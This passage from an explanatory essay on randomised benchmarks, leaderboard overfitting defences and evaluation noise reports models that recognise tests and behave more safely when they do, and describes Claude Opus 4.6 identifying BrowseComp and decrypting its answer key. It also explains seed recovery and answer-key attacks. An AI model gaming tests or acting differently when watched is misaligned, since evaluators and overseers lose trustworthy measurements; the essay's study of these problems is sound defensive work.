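A developer who knows how the coin will land can prepare for the right form and gain 10 points at a cost of 6. Shuffling the options lowered the always-A model's average score from 70% to 62.5%, but the model could undo this if it had the seed and the shuffling program. It could work out which option was originally A, choose that option whenever it did not know the answer, and score 70% again under every shuffle.

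A test-taker can work out the seed without a leak if there are few possible seeds. Suppose a harness picks one of 1,000 seeds to shuffle the answer options. Four options have 24 possible orders, so three questions have 24³, or 13,824, combinations of orders. An agent that can run code and knows the original order of the options in three questions could usually identify the seed, then undo the shuffle on the rest.

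Researchers often publish a fixed seed so that others can reproduce their results. For example, Devbunova (2026) used the seed 42 in every script for *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* This does no harm when nobody is competing for a score, but on a leaderboard a published seed turns a random test into a fixed one. A secret seed that never changes also produces a fixed test, which developers can learn by pooling their observations. It is safer to draw a new seed after each developer has submitted a model and to keep it out of any file the model can read. The tester can still publish the seed after the run.

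### Models that recognise a test

A model may also respond to the fact that it is being tested at all. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of risky requests in real use, but only to 4% when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured rate is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%

which is 4.8 percentage points too low. Shuffling the questions or their options leaves this figure as it is, because a shuffled test still looks like a test. The whole error stays in the offset.

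Research suggests that models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test session as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three proprietary families, the newest model in the study scored highest.

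This measures what models can recognise when asked. It does not show that they think about it unprompted or act on it, and it assumes they answer honestly. The real sessions came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. The model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the real sessions seemed, and sessions with one Claude model looked the most real to every judge.

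The layout of a benchmark question is one clue that it belongs to a test. Devbunova trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. The probe labelled 94.5% of real user requests as tests after another model had rewritten them in benchmark format, and it missed every test question in conversational form. Rewriting requests in a formal tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. The probe had learned to recognise the template, and shuffling the answer options leaves the template unchanged.

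A second probe, trained on both kinds of content in both formats, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly identified all the conversational test questions. The model therefore represents more than the layout, although the probe may have learned to recognise the single collection of dialogues that all the conversational questions came from. The study covers only one 8-billion-parameter model.

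Randomising the layout as well would remove some clues, but probably fewer for larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to explain why they thought a prompt was a test. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial-looking details. In the largest, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% involved a remembered benchmark or an inference about the purpose of the question. These explanations may not reflect how a model reached its verdict.

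Singh and Chaudhary then edited 200 prompts that the models had classified as tests with high confidence, replacing typical test phrases with more natural ones. On average, the models reclassified 48% of the prompts as real use after this change. Also altering the models' internal activity raised the figure to 71%, but a tester can do that only with access to the model's internals.

Testers cannot just discard the runs in which a model has noticed the test, because models rarely say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. Probes could separate tests from real requests in all six, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of suspicion. The models were hardly more likely to voice suspicion on the prompts that the probe rated most test-like. Some frontier models mention being tested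 more often. The paper cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model did so too frequently.

Recognising a test does not necessarily raise a model's score. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which signs of a test made models write longer explanations and more cautious answers without necessarily doing the task better. Such a shift probably matters more for tests of safety or style than for tests of knowledge.

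Claude Opus 4.6 got at the answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, by recognising the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model suspected it was being tested, went through a list of known benchmarks and identified the right one. It then found the password in the benchmark's public code and decrypted all 1,266 answers. Reordering the questions would not have prevented this. Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions of various kinds in one configuration and reran those questions without the leaks. Eight of the answers were still right, so the total score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

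To move the effect of recognition out of the offset, a tester would have to vary what the model recognises, which means making tests look like real use. One method takes a real conversation and has the model under test rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, how real a conversation looked still depended on which model had originally taken part. If tests and real requests did become indistinguishable, any conversation could be either one, and the model would be much like an applicant who does not know which rule will apply. A model that behaved well only to pass tests would then have to behave well in real use too.

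## Developers who see their scores again and again

Developers can work out the answers to a hidden test from their scores, without seeing the questions. Suppose a developer submits a list of answers to a yes/no test, then changes one answer and submits the list again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each item, the developer can recover the whole answer key with one more submission than there are items.

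A developer who keeps every change that raises the score and drops the others slowly fits the model to one set of items, though few do this on purpose. Researchers call the result adaptive overfitting. Hidden tests can also be used heavily. By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest on reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses how competitions score their entries.

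In S(r) = T + O + E(r), the draw r is now the tester's one-off choice of items for the hidden test. If a developer chooses a model without seeing any scores, E(r) averages zero over all the tests the tester could have drawn. A developer who chooses by score tends to pick models that happen to score too high on this test, so the average error of the chosen models is above zero. Dither has to be independent of the signal, but here the developer learns a little more about the draw from each score, so later models come to depend on the draw.

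### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how fast this can happen. In a slightly stronger version, the developer does the following:

1. Submit k lists of random answers to n yes/no items.
2. Reverse every answer in the lists that score below half.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the lists now give.

The score of a random list has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 items. After the reversals no list is below half, and the average accuracy is

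1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

or 50.4%. Each list is therefore a very weak guide to each answer. But the lists are independent, so their votes add up. If each of k votes is right with probability 1/2 + δ, the majority is right with a probability of about 1/2 + δ√(2k/π), as long as the gain is small. With δ = 1/√(2πn), this becomes

1/2 + √(k/n)/π

For 100 lists and 10,000 items, the accuracy is 53.2%. Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which makes the gain about 30% smaller. The table compares the vote with keeping the best list. It uses a more exact formula because the one above overstates the gain when k is close to n.

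| Lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Either one on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the largest error in the scores of k models chosen in advance generally grows like √(log(k)/n), where n is the number of test questions, but a developer who combines models based on their scores can raise it to about √(k/n).

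Rounding the published scores does little to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that it works as long as each published score is within 1/√n of the exact one, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items. Dither theory helps explain why. If the tester rounds to whole percentage points, the scores of lists of random answers have a standard deviation of half a step, and Gaussian noise of that size almost meets Schuchman's condition. The developer's random answers act as dither for the leaderboard, so averaging the rounded scores over many lists reveals differences far smaller than one point.

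### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a defence called Thresholdout. It requires two sets of data, a training set that the developer can see and a held-out set that only the program can see. For each model, the program takes these steps:

1. Calculate the model's average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise, return the training score.
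3. Otherwise, return the held-out score plus random noise, and deduct one from a budget B.
4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

From most replies, the developer therefore learns only that the training score was about right. The noise ensures that replacing one held-out item would barely change the probability of any reply, a property known as differential privacy. The developer can no longer learn much by changing one answer at a time, because the noise hides the effect on the score. A developer could still submit the same model many times and average the noisy replies, but each reply uses up some of the budget.

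Noise added after rounding does not help a quantizer, but it suits Thresholdout, whose purpose is to remove information from a finished score.

The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that every reply is within a chosen distance of the model's true average until the developer has submitted B models that overfit the training data. The number of held-out items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models and roughly with the square root of B. A benchmark without a training set could use the same method, since Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from anywhere. For instance, the developer could state an expected score for the program to confirm or correct.

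One test of Thresholdout used data with nothing to learn. Each of 20,000 examples had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, and half of the examples were held out. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then predicted the label by a vote of 500 of them, much like the majority vote of random lists. Without Thresholdout, the resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both halves, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by up to 4 points, the size of the threshold. When 20 of the attributes contained some information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

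### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence is meant for leaderboards, where people mainly want to know the best score so far. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) says that it is more accurate for this purpose than the reusable held-out set. The Ladder keeps the best published score R and a fixed step η, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the exact score on the hidden items.
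2. If it exceeds R by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish the result as the new R.
3. Otherwise, show the old R again.

Suppose the test has 10,000 items, the step is one percentage point and the best published score is 50%. A list of random answers has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 51%. Once the Ladder has published a score of 51%, the next improvement requires a score above 52%, which happens about once in 30,000 tries. A developer who submits 100 random lists will probably see the published score improve once and otherwise stay the same, which leaves almost nothing for a majority vote to combine.

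Without added noise, an audio input of 0.3Δ always rounds to 0, and the listener loses the difference. The Ladder relies on this loss. A submission that is 0.3η better than the best gets the same reply every time, so the developer cannot learn from the difference. Dither would normally defeat such rounding, as random lists do on an ordinary leaderboard, but it needs many readings against the same levels. The Ladder raises the score to beat after each success, so a developer gets at most one success per level.

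The proof depends on counting the different score histories a developer could see. The developer sees only which submissions improved the score and to what level, and with a step of 5 points there can be only about 20 improvements. This limits the number of possible histories, and so the number of models the developer could ever be led to submit. The hidden test only has to be large enough to be accurate for all of those models at once.

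Blum and Hardt show that, for k submissions scored on n hidden items, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and that no method can do better than √(log(k)/n). Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many items, whereas with a square root it would take four times as many. The table shows how many hidden items the published formulas require for results within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, except in the second row. That row shows the test size at which a majority vote of random lists of answers would gain 10 points on an ordinary leaderboard, so a smaller test would certainly be unsafe.

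| Method | Items for 1,000 submissions | Items for 1,000,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores, models chosen in advance | 530 | 880 |
| Ordinary scores, majority-vote attack | 10,000 | 10 million |
| The Ladder, step of 5 points | 50,000 | 81,000 |
| Thresholdout, budget of 10 | 17 million | 28 million |

The Ladder's advantage appears only with very many submissions. Thresholdout has a broader guarantee, since it covers every model and not just the best. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and in their experiment 10,000 held-out examples were enough.

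The Ladder's other drawback is that developers receive no score for a model that fails to beat the best by a full step. A second version therefore sets the step automatically and publishes a score if the improvement exceeds its standard error. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as mainly heuristic. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a competition on the data science platform Kaggle, only a few places in the top ten changed.

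Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, removed the score altogether. AI agents that developed machine-learning models saw only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. On eight datasets, they did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. Hiding the scores may therefore do little to hinder an honest developer.

The protection weakens if one participant can use several accounts, each with its own ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden items has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Scoring models on several criteria has a similar effect, because a model that is not the best overall may be the best under some weighting of the tasks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that once the number of criteria is of the order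 of log k, the required test size again grows like √k, even if the leaderboard reports only the best value for each weighting.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a form of majority vote. Each submission was a program that chose at random which of two language models would answer each question. One leaderboard showed a score only when it set a new overall record. The other showed a submission's score on every task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten them all. The final program came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials with the first leaderboard and 95% with the second. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, so they do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

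### A fresh subset for every submission

A tester could instead score each submission on a fresh random subset of the hidden items. The purpose here is to blur the scores, though random rules can also deter developers from preparing for a particular form of a test. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) proves that the randomness of the subset can provide enough protection without added noise.

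Suppose that each list of random answers is scored on 100 items out of 10,000. Its score now has a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 0.5. After the reversals, a list is right on 54% of the 100 items that counted, on average, but still on only 50% of the other 9,900. For k lists and subsets of w items, the majority vote has an accuracy on the full pool of about

1/2 + √(kw)/(πn)

With 100 lists, this is 50.3% instead of 53.2%, but with 10,000 lists it is 53.2% again. The gain depends only on k × w, the total number of answers the tester has marked, which is a million for both 100 full tests and 10,000 small ones.

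An honest developer also has to average 100 scores of the same model to bring the error from the subsets back down to 0.5 points, which takes as many marked answers as one full test. Small subsets therefore protect the pool mainly by making each score less precise. Averaging over subsets lets a developer recover the score that the tester wanted to blur, much as averaging over dither lets a listener recover the signal. The average converges on the model's score on these 10,000 items, including any luck the model has with them, and not on its accuracy on all possible items.

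Coarse rounding again helps the tester, because the protection is stronger when a reply has fewer possible values. In Blanc's theorem, the pool needs on the order of w√(ky) items, where y is the number of possible replies. For 10,000 pass-or-fail replies (k) based on 100 items each (w), this is about 14,000 items times a constant, whereas a separate set of items for each submission would take a million. Replies with 101 possible scores would need about seven times as many items as pass-or-fail replies.

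### How much overfitting occurs

Ordinary development has produced much less overfitting than these attacks. The best evidence comes from Kaggle, which splits each hidden test into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used once at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions and found that they agreed closely. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small tests or had not split the items at random.

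In the same period, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, and attributes the drops largely to differences between the old and new images. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that models that did better on the old ImageNet test also did better on the new one, with remarkable consistency. This is weaker evidence than the Kaggle study, because a drop in accuracy on new images could come from overfitting, a change in difficulty, or both.

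There are several explanations for the mild results. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* points to the similarity between models, since a thousand models that make mostly the same mistakes give far fewer than a thousand independent chances to be lucky. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful methods are simple to describe. They had one agent develop a model using validation scores, then gave a second agent a description of at most 32 tokens and no access to the validation data. The second agent largely matched the first one's results, so most of the progress cannot have come from quirks of the validation set.

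That changed when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to do whatever it took to maximise the score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, results were more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. So the reassuring findings depend partly on what developers, or their agents, are trying to do.

### Choosing the luckiest model

A developer can also gain from repeated scores without learning anything about the items, by testing several models and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

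To measure the effect of luck, researchers submitted the same model to Arena twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who is allowed to hide the lower score benefits from this noise. If the margins of about 20 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

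The size of the gain in practice is less clear. The simulation by Singh and colleagues helps little because their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and it estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

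Arena also points out that the gain shrinks as new votes come in. The new votes are independent of the developer's choice, so their errors average zero. With a fixed set of hidden questions, the gain does not shrink in this way. In response to the criticism, Arena said it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. However, new votes do not remove any gain a developer has made by learning the voters' tastes. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena notes that this test has fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the site itself may differ.

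Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could withstand. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies get lucky on the same items. In their examples, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

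The method was applied to 394 pairs of models with adjacent ranks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six fixed benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tried only one model. Of the three remaining leads, the one held by the third-ranked model is no longer significant if its developer tried three or more variants.

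## What the added noise costs

A top score can be too high even if every developer submits only one model and hides nothing. The top-ranked model was probably lucky as well as good, and random draws of questions are one source of luck.

Dither does not mislead listeners, because a digital recording contains tens of thousands of samples a second and nobody picks out the highest one. It would mislead anyone who did. With uniform dither, an input of 0.3Δ, where Δ is the quantisation step, gives an output of Δ 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average output is right. But the highest of ten readings is Δ 97% of the time. The average error is zero only if readings are not selected for being high.

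### The luckiest of ten models

Suppose that ten equally good models take a test whose scores have a standard error of 2 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the best one, gives a formula for how far the best measured score is expected to exceed the truth:

(1 − h²) × σ × c

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The factor c is the average value of the highest of K draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. If the ten models are equally good, h² is 0 and the winner's score is too high by 1.54 × 2, or about 3.1 points. With a hundred equally good models, it is too high by 5 points. Real differences between models reduce this excess. If the ten models' true abilities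 also had a standard deviation of 2 points, the excess would be 2.2 points.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the chance selection of tasks inflates the winning score on real leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, they drew 268 tasks at random thousands of times, allowing repeats, and ranked the entries again each time. They recorded how far each winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on all 500, then scaled the average down to allow for the smaller number of tasks. The result was 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%.

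As a check, models were ranked on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's two scores differed by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after it. On the full benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.9 points, and the two largest values came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks.

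All these benchmarks use fixed tasks, so a tester cannot avoid the problem by refusing to randomise. With a fixed set, the same models get lucky in every run, and the stable ranking hides this. However, giving each model its own random draw of tasks makes models harder to compare.

### Shared items and separate items

At an accuracy of 70% on 500 items, a score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 points. If two such models answer separate random draws, the variances of their scores add up, and the difference between them has a standard error of 2.9 points. If they answer the same items, an unusually hard draw lowers both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula:

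SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual items. Sharing a draw therefore works a little like subtractive dither, except that the two copies of the noise match only as far as the models find the same items hard.

| Design | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for significance at the 5% level | Items per model for the same precision with separate draws |
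|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 2.9 points | 5.7 points | 500 |
| Shared draw, ρ = 0.3 | 2.4 points | 4.8 points | 714 |
| Shared draw, ρ = 0.5 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points | 1,000 |
| Shared draw, ρ = 0.7 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points | 1,667 |

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks, so the last row is the best case. The middle of the range is more typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the difference between two models has about the same standard error as a single score. That implies a correlation of about 0.5. Sharing questions also makes the top score less misleading, because luck common to all the models doesn't affect which one scores highest. With a correlation of 0.5, the top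 score's excess among ten equally good models falls from 3.1 points to 2.2.

However, a shared draw is easier to learn. If the tester examines one model in March and another in June on the same 500 items, the items could leak to the second developer in the intervening three months. Testing all the models at once avoids this, but new models appear all year. The tester could instead make a new draw in June and run the March model on it again, if its developer still offers it.

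Many benchmarks test different models on partly overlapping sets of questions. LiveCodeBench, for example, is a programming test that grows over time. In the results that Stanford AIMS Lab describes, older models have attempted 713 or 880 problems and newer ones 1,055. A paired comparison of an older and a newer model can use only the problems both attempted, which are also the ones most likely to have been in the newer model's training data.

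Miller points out that two developers who test on different random subsets can still make a valid comparison by reporting their scores and standard errors. But those standard errors have to be right, and the usual formula assumes that each item is an independent draw. For one of Anthropic's models, that formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Miller got 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping. A tester who generates many variants from a few templates has the same problem. On tests with fewer than a few hundred items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual error bars are too narrow.

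### How noisy benchmarks are

Wang separates two kinds of noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Their variances add up to the total variance. Rerunning a fixed test, however many times, reveals only the prediction noise.

For agents, prediction noise (the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks) is large by itself. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models with two kinds of agent software and two settings for randomness. Each of the twelve combinations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between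 runs. A score of 34.4% on 500 tasks has a total standard error of 2.1 points, so prediction noise accounts for about half of the total variance. This is a rough estimate from only ten runs, and other combinations gave quite different shares. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025), which ran each configuration three times, found that single runs reversed the ranking of at least one pair of models in 10 of 12 comparisons.

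Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than the remaining data noise, because pairing their results cancels much of the data noise but none of the prediction noise. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, the difference between two models scoring about 50% must be 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Repeated answers take more computing time but do not use up more of the question pool.

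Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, can remove prediction noise, but it can also change the average score. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable option. If it answers a true/false question correctly with probability 0.3 at temperature 1, its average score on that question is 0.3, but at temperature 0 it scores 0 every time. Random sampling preserves the 0.3 on average, just as uniform dither does for the input of 0.3Δ.

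Miller considers a test where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With one answer per question, the total variance is the same at temperature 0 and temperature 1. Averaging many answers per question cuts it to a third at temperature 1 but has no effect at temperature 0, where all the noise has become data noise. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%. Wang found a similar trade-off between the two kinds of noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed the same. Temperature 0 does not make agents repeatable either, since the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues still varied by several points.

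Even a tester who models both kinds of noise can underestimate them. In the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory, the chance of passing depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and repeated runs should vary like tosses of a biased coin. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, applied this model to AIME 2025 and to Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. It fitted markedly better when they let the chance of passing vary around the predicted value. In such a model, the number of passes in n runs has a variance of

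n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1))

where p is the average chance of passing and a smaller κ means more extra variation. If κ were 9, ten runs would have 1.9 times the variance of coin tosses. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. That matters most for agents with similar scores.

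A benchmark can tolerate more noise when the models' scores are further apart. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compares signal with noise on 30 benchmarks. It defines signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's average score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of its training, divided by the average of that score.

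One study tested how well small models predict large ones. It used existing models of several sizes, each trained on one of 25 datasets, and counted how often two small models ranked in the same order as their billion-parameter counterparts. Signal and noise each predicted this poorly on their own, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. Using fewer questions sometimes helped. Together, 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a better ratio than the whole test and predicted the order correctly 2.6 percentage points more often.

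Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability of the correct answer helped far more. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6, and the share of correct predictions rose from 51%, no better than a coin toss, to 90%. Right-or-wrong marking is a coarse form of rounding that hides differences between weak models that nearly always fail.

These figures are little help in understanding random draws, because the questions stayed fixed while the model changed. The ratio also doesn't separate ability from exploiting patterns in the test, so if some models gain more than others from a lopsided answer key, the resulting gap counts as signal. Settings outside the test can add error that resembles neither kind of noise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing the computing resources available to an agent moved its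 score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points. A tester who always uses the same resources would not see that variation.

### Reducing the noise without fixing the test

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the pool into groups and draws a set number of items at random from each. Suppose a model passes 95% of the easy half of a pool and 45% of the hard half. A simple draw of 500 items might contain 270 easy ones or 230, and this variation contributes to the standard error of 2.05 points. If the tester draws exactly 250 from each half, the standard error falls to 1.7 points. Every item still has the same chance of appearing, so a developer can't tell which ones to prepare for.

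The gain from stratification mostly disappears when models share a draw. An extra 20 hard items would lower both scores by similar amounts, so the difference between them would barely change. Stratification is therefore most useful with separate draws, where it recovers some of the precision lost by not sharing. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues estimated the excess in the top score at 1.20 points when they kept the mix of software projects in SWE-bench Verified roughly constant, and at 1.12 points in a simple draw. The entries had all attempted the same tasks, so keeping the mix constant could remove little more of the luck.

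Balanced orders apply the same idea to answer options. If the tester shuffles the options of 1,000 four-option items independently, the score of a model that knows half the answers and picks A for the rest has a standard deviation of 0.97 points. Placing exactly 250 right answers at each letter, in random order, reduces the standard deviation to 0.68 points. Balanced keys on the SAT helped candidates who could count how often each letter had been right. A model that receives every question in a separate request cannot keep that count, although an agent that can read the whole test file could.

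Audio engineers make rounding errors cancel with a technique called noise shaping. The converter subtracts each rounding error from the next input before rounding it. With a constant input of 0.3Δ, the first reading is 0, an error of −0.3Δ. The converter then raises the next input to 0.6Δ, which rounds to Δ, an error of +0.4Δ, and lowers the one after that to −0.1Δ. Ten readings give 0, Δ, 0, 0, Δ, 0, 0, 0, Δ and 0, whose average is exactly 0.3Δ. With ordinary uniform dither, the average of ten readings would typically be off by about 0.14Δ.

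The errors are still there, but they now alternate quickly, which puts most of the noise at high frequencies. More elaborate versions reduce the noise around 4 kHz, where hearing is most sensitive. Gerzon and Craven (1989) showed that engineers can approximate any shape of noise spectrum, but that each shape has a minimum noise level, which depends on how much information the digital channel can carry. At that minimum, reducing the noise at some frequencies increases it at others.

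A stratified test resembles this in that unusually easy selections in different places cannot add up to distort the total. But stratifying does not add noise elsewhere, since the scores for the easy and hard halves are no noisier than before. A deliberately uneven draw is a closer parallel. If only strong models matter, the tester might take 400 hard items and 100 easy ones, then weight the two halves equally. The standard error falls from 3.1 points to 2.5 on the hard half and rises from 1.4 to 2.2 on the easy half.

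The parallel is loose, since test items have no frequencies and a tester never learns the error on one item in time to correct for it on the next. Noise shaping used alone also produces a pattern, so the ten readings above would repeat forever. Dither breaks up the pattern, and for a similar reason the tester should keep drawing items at random within each group. A perfectly balanced but fixed list would have little noise, but it would lose the protection that random selection provides.

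### Committing to a seed

A randomly drawn test is hard to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether the tester picked a draw that gave the result they wanted. A tester who knew how two equally good models had done on every item could try 1,000 seeds and pick one that put their preferred model more than 6 points ahead. Publishing the seed in advance would prevent this, but it would also reveal to developers which questions will be used.

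The tester can avoid both problems with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a piece of data but that nobody can feasibly turn back into it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the deadline for submissions, publish the program that makes the draw, a hash of a long random secret and a hash of every item in the pool.
2. After the deadline, combine the secret with a random number from a public source, such as a lottery, to make the seed.
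3. Test all the models on the items that the seed selects.
4. Publish the secret, the selected items and every model's result on each item.
5. Retire those items.

Anyone can then compute the hashes, rerun the program and confirm that it selects the same items. Without the lottery number, a tester could try many secrets before committing to one. The secret has to be long, or a developer could hash every possible value until one matched.

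The tester has to publish the items so that others can check the test, and must then retire them. If ten models share a draw of 500 from a pool of 10,000, the tester loses 500 items. Ten separate draws would use up about 4,000. Publishing generated questions also reveals their templates, so a new seed alone may not be enough for the next test.

The seed reproduces the questions but not the answers, which vary between runs and cannot be collected again once a company withdraws its model. The results for each question are therefore also worth keeping. Wang recommends that leaderboards release them, ideally with several answers per question, so that outsiders can make paired comparisons and measure both kinds of noise themselves.
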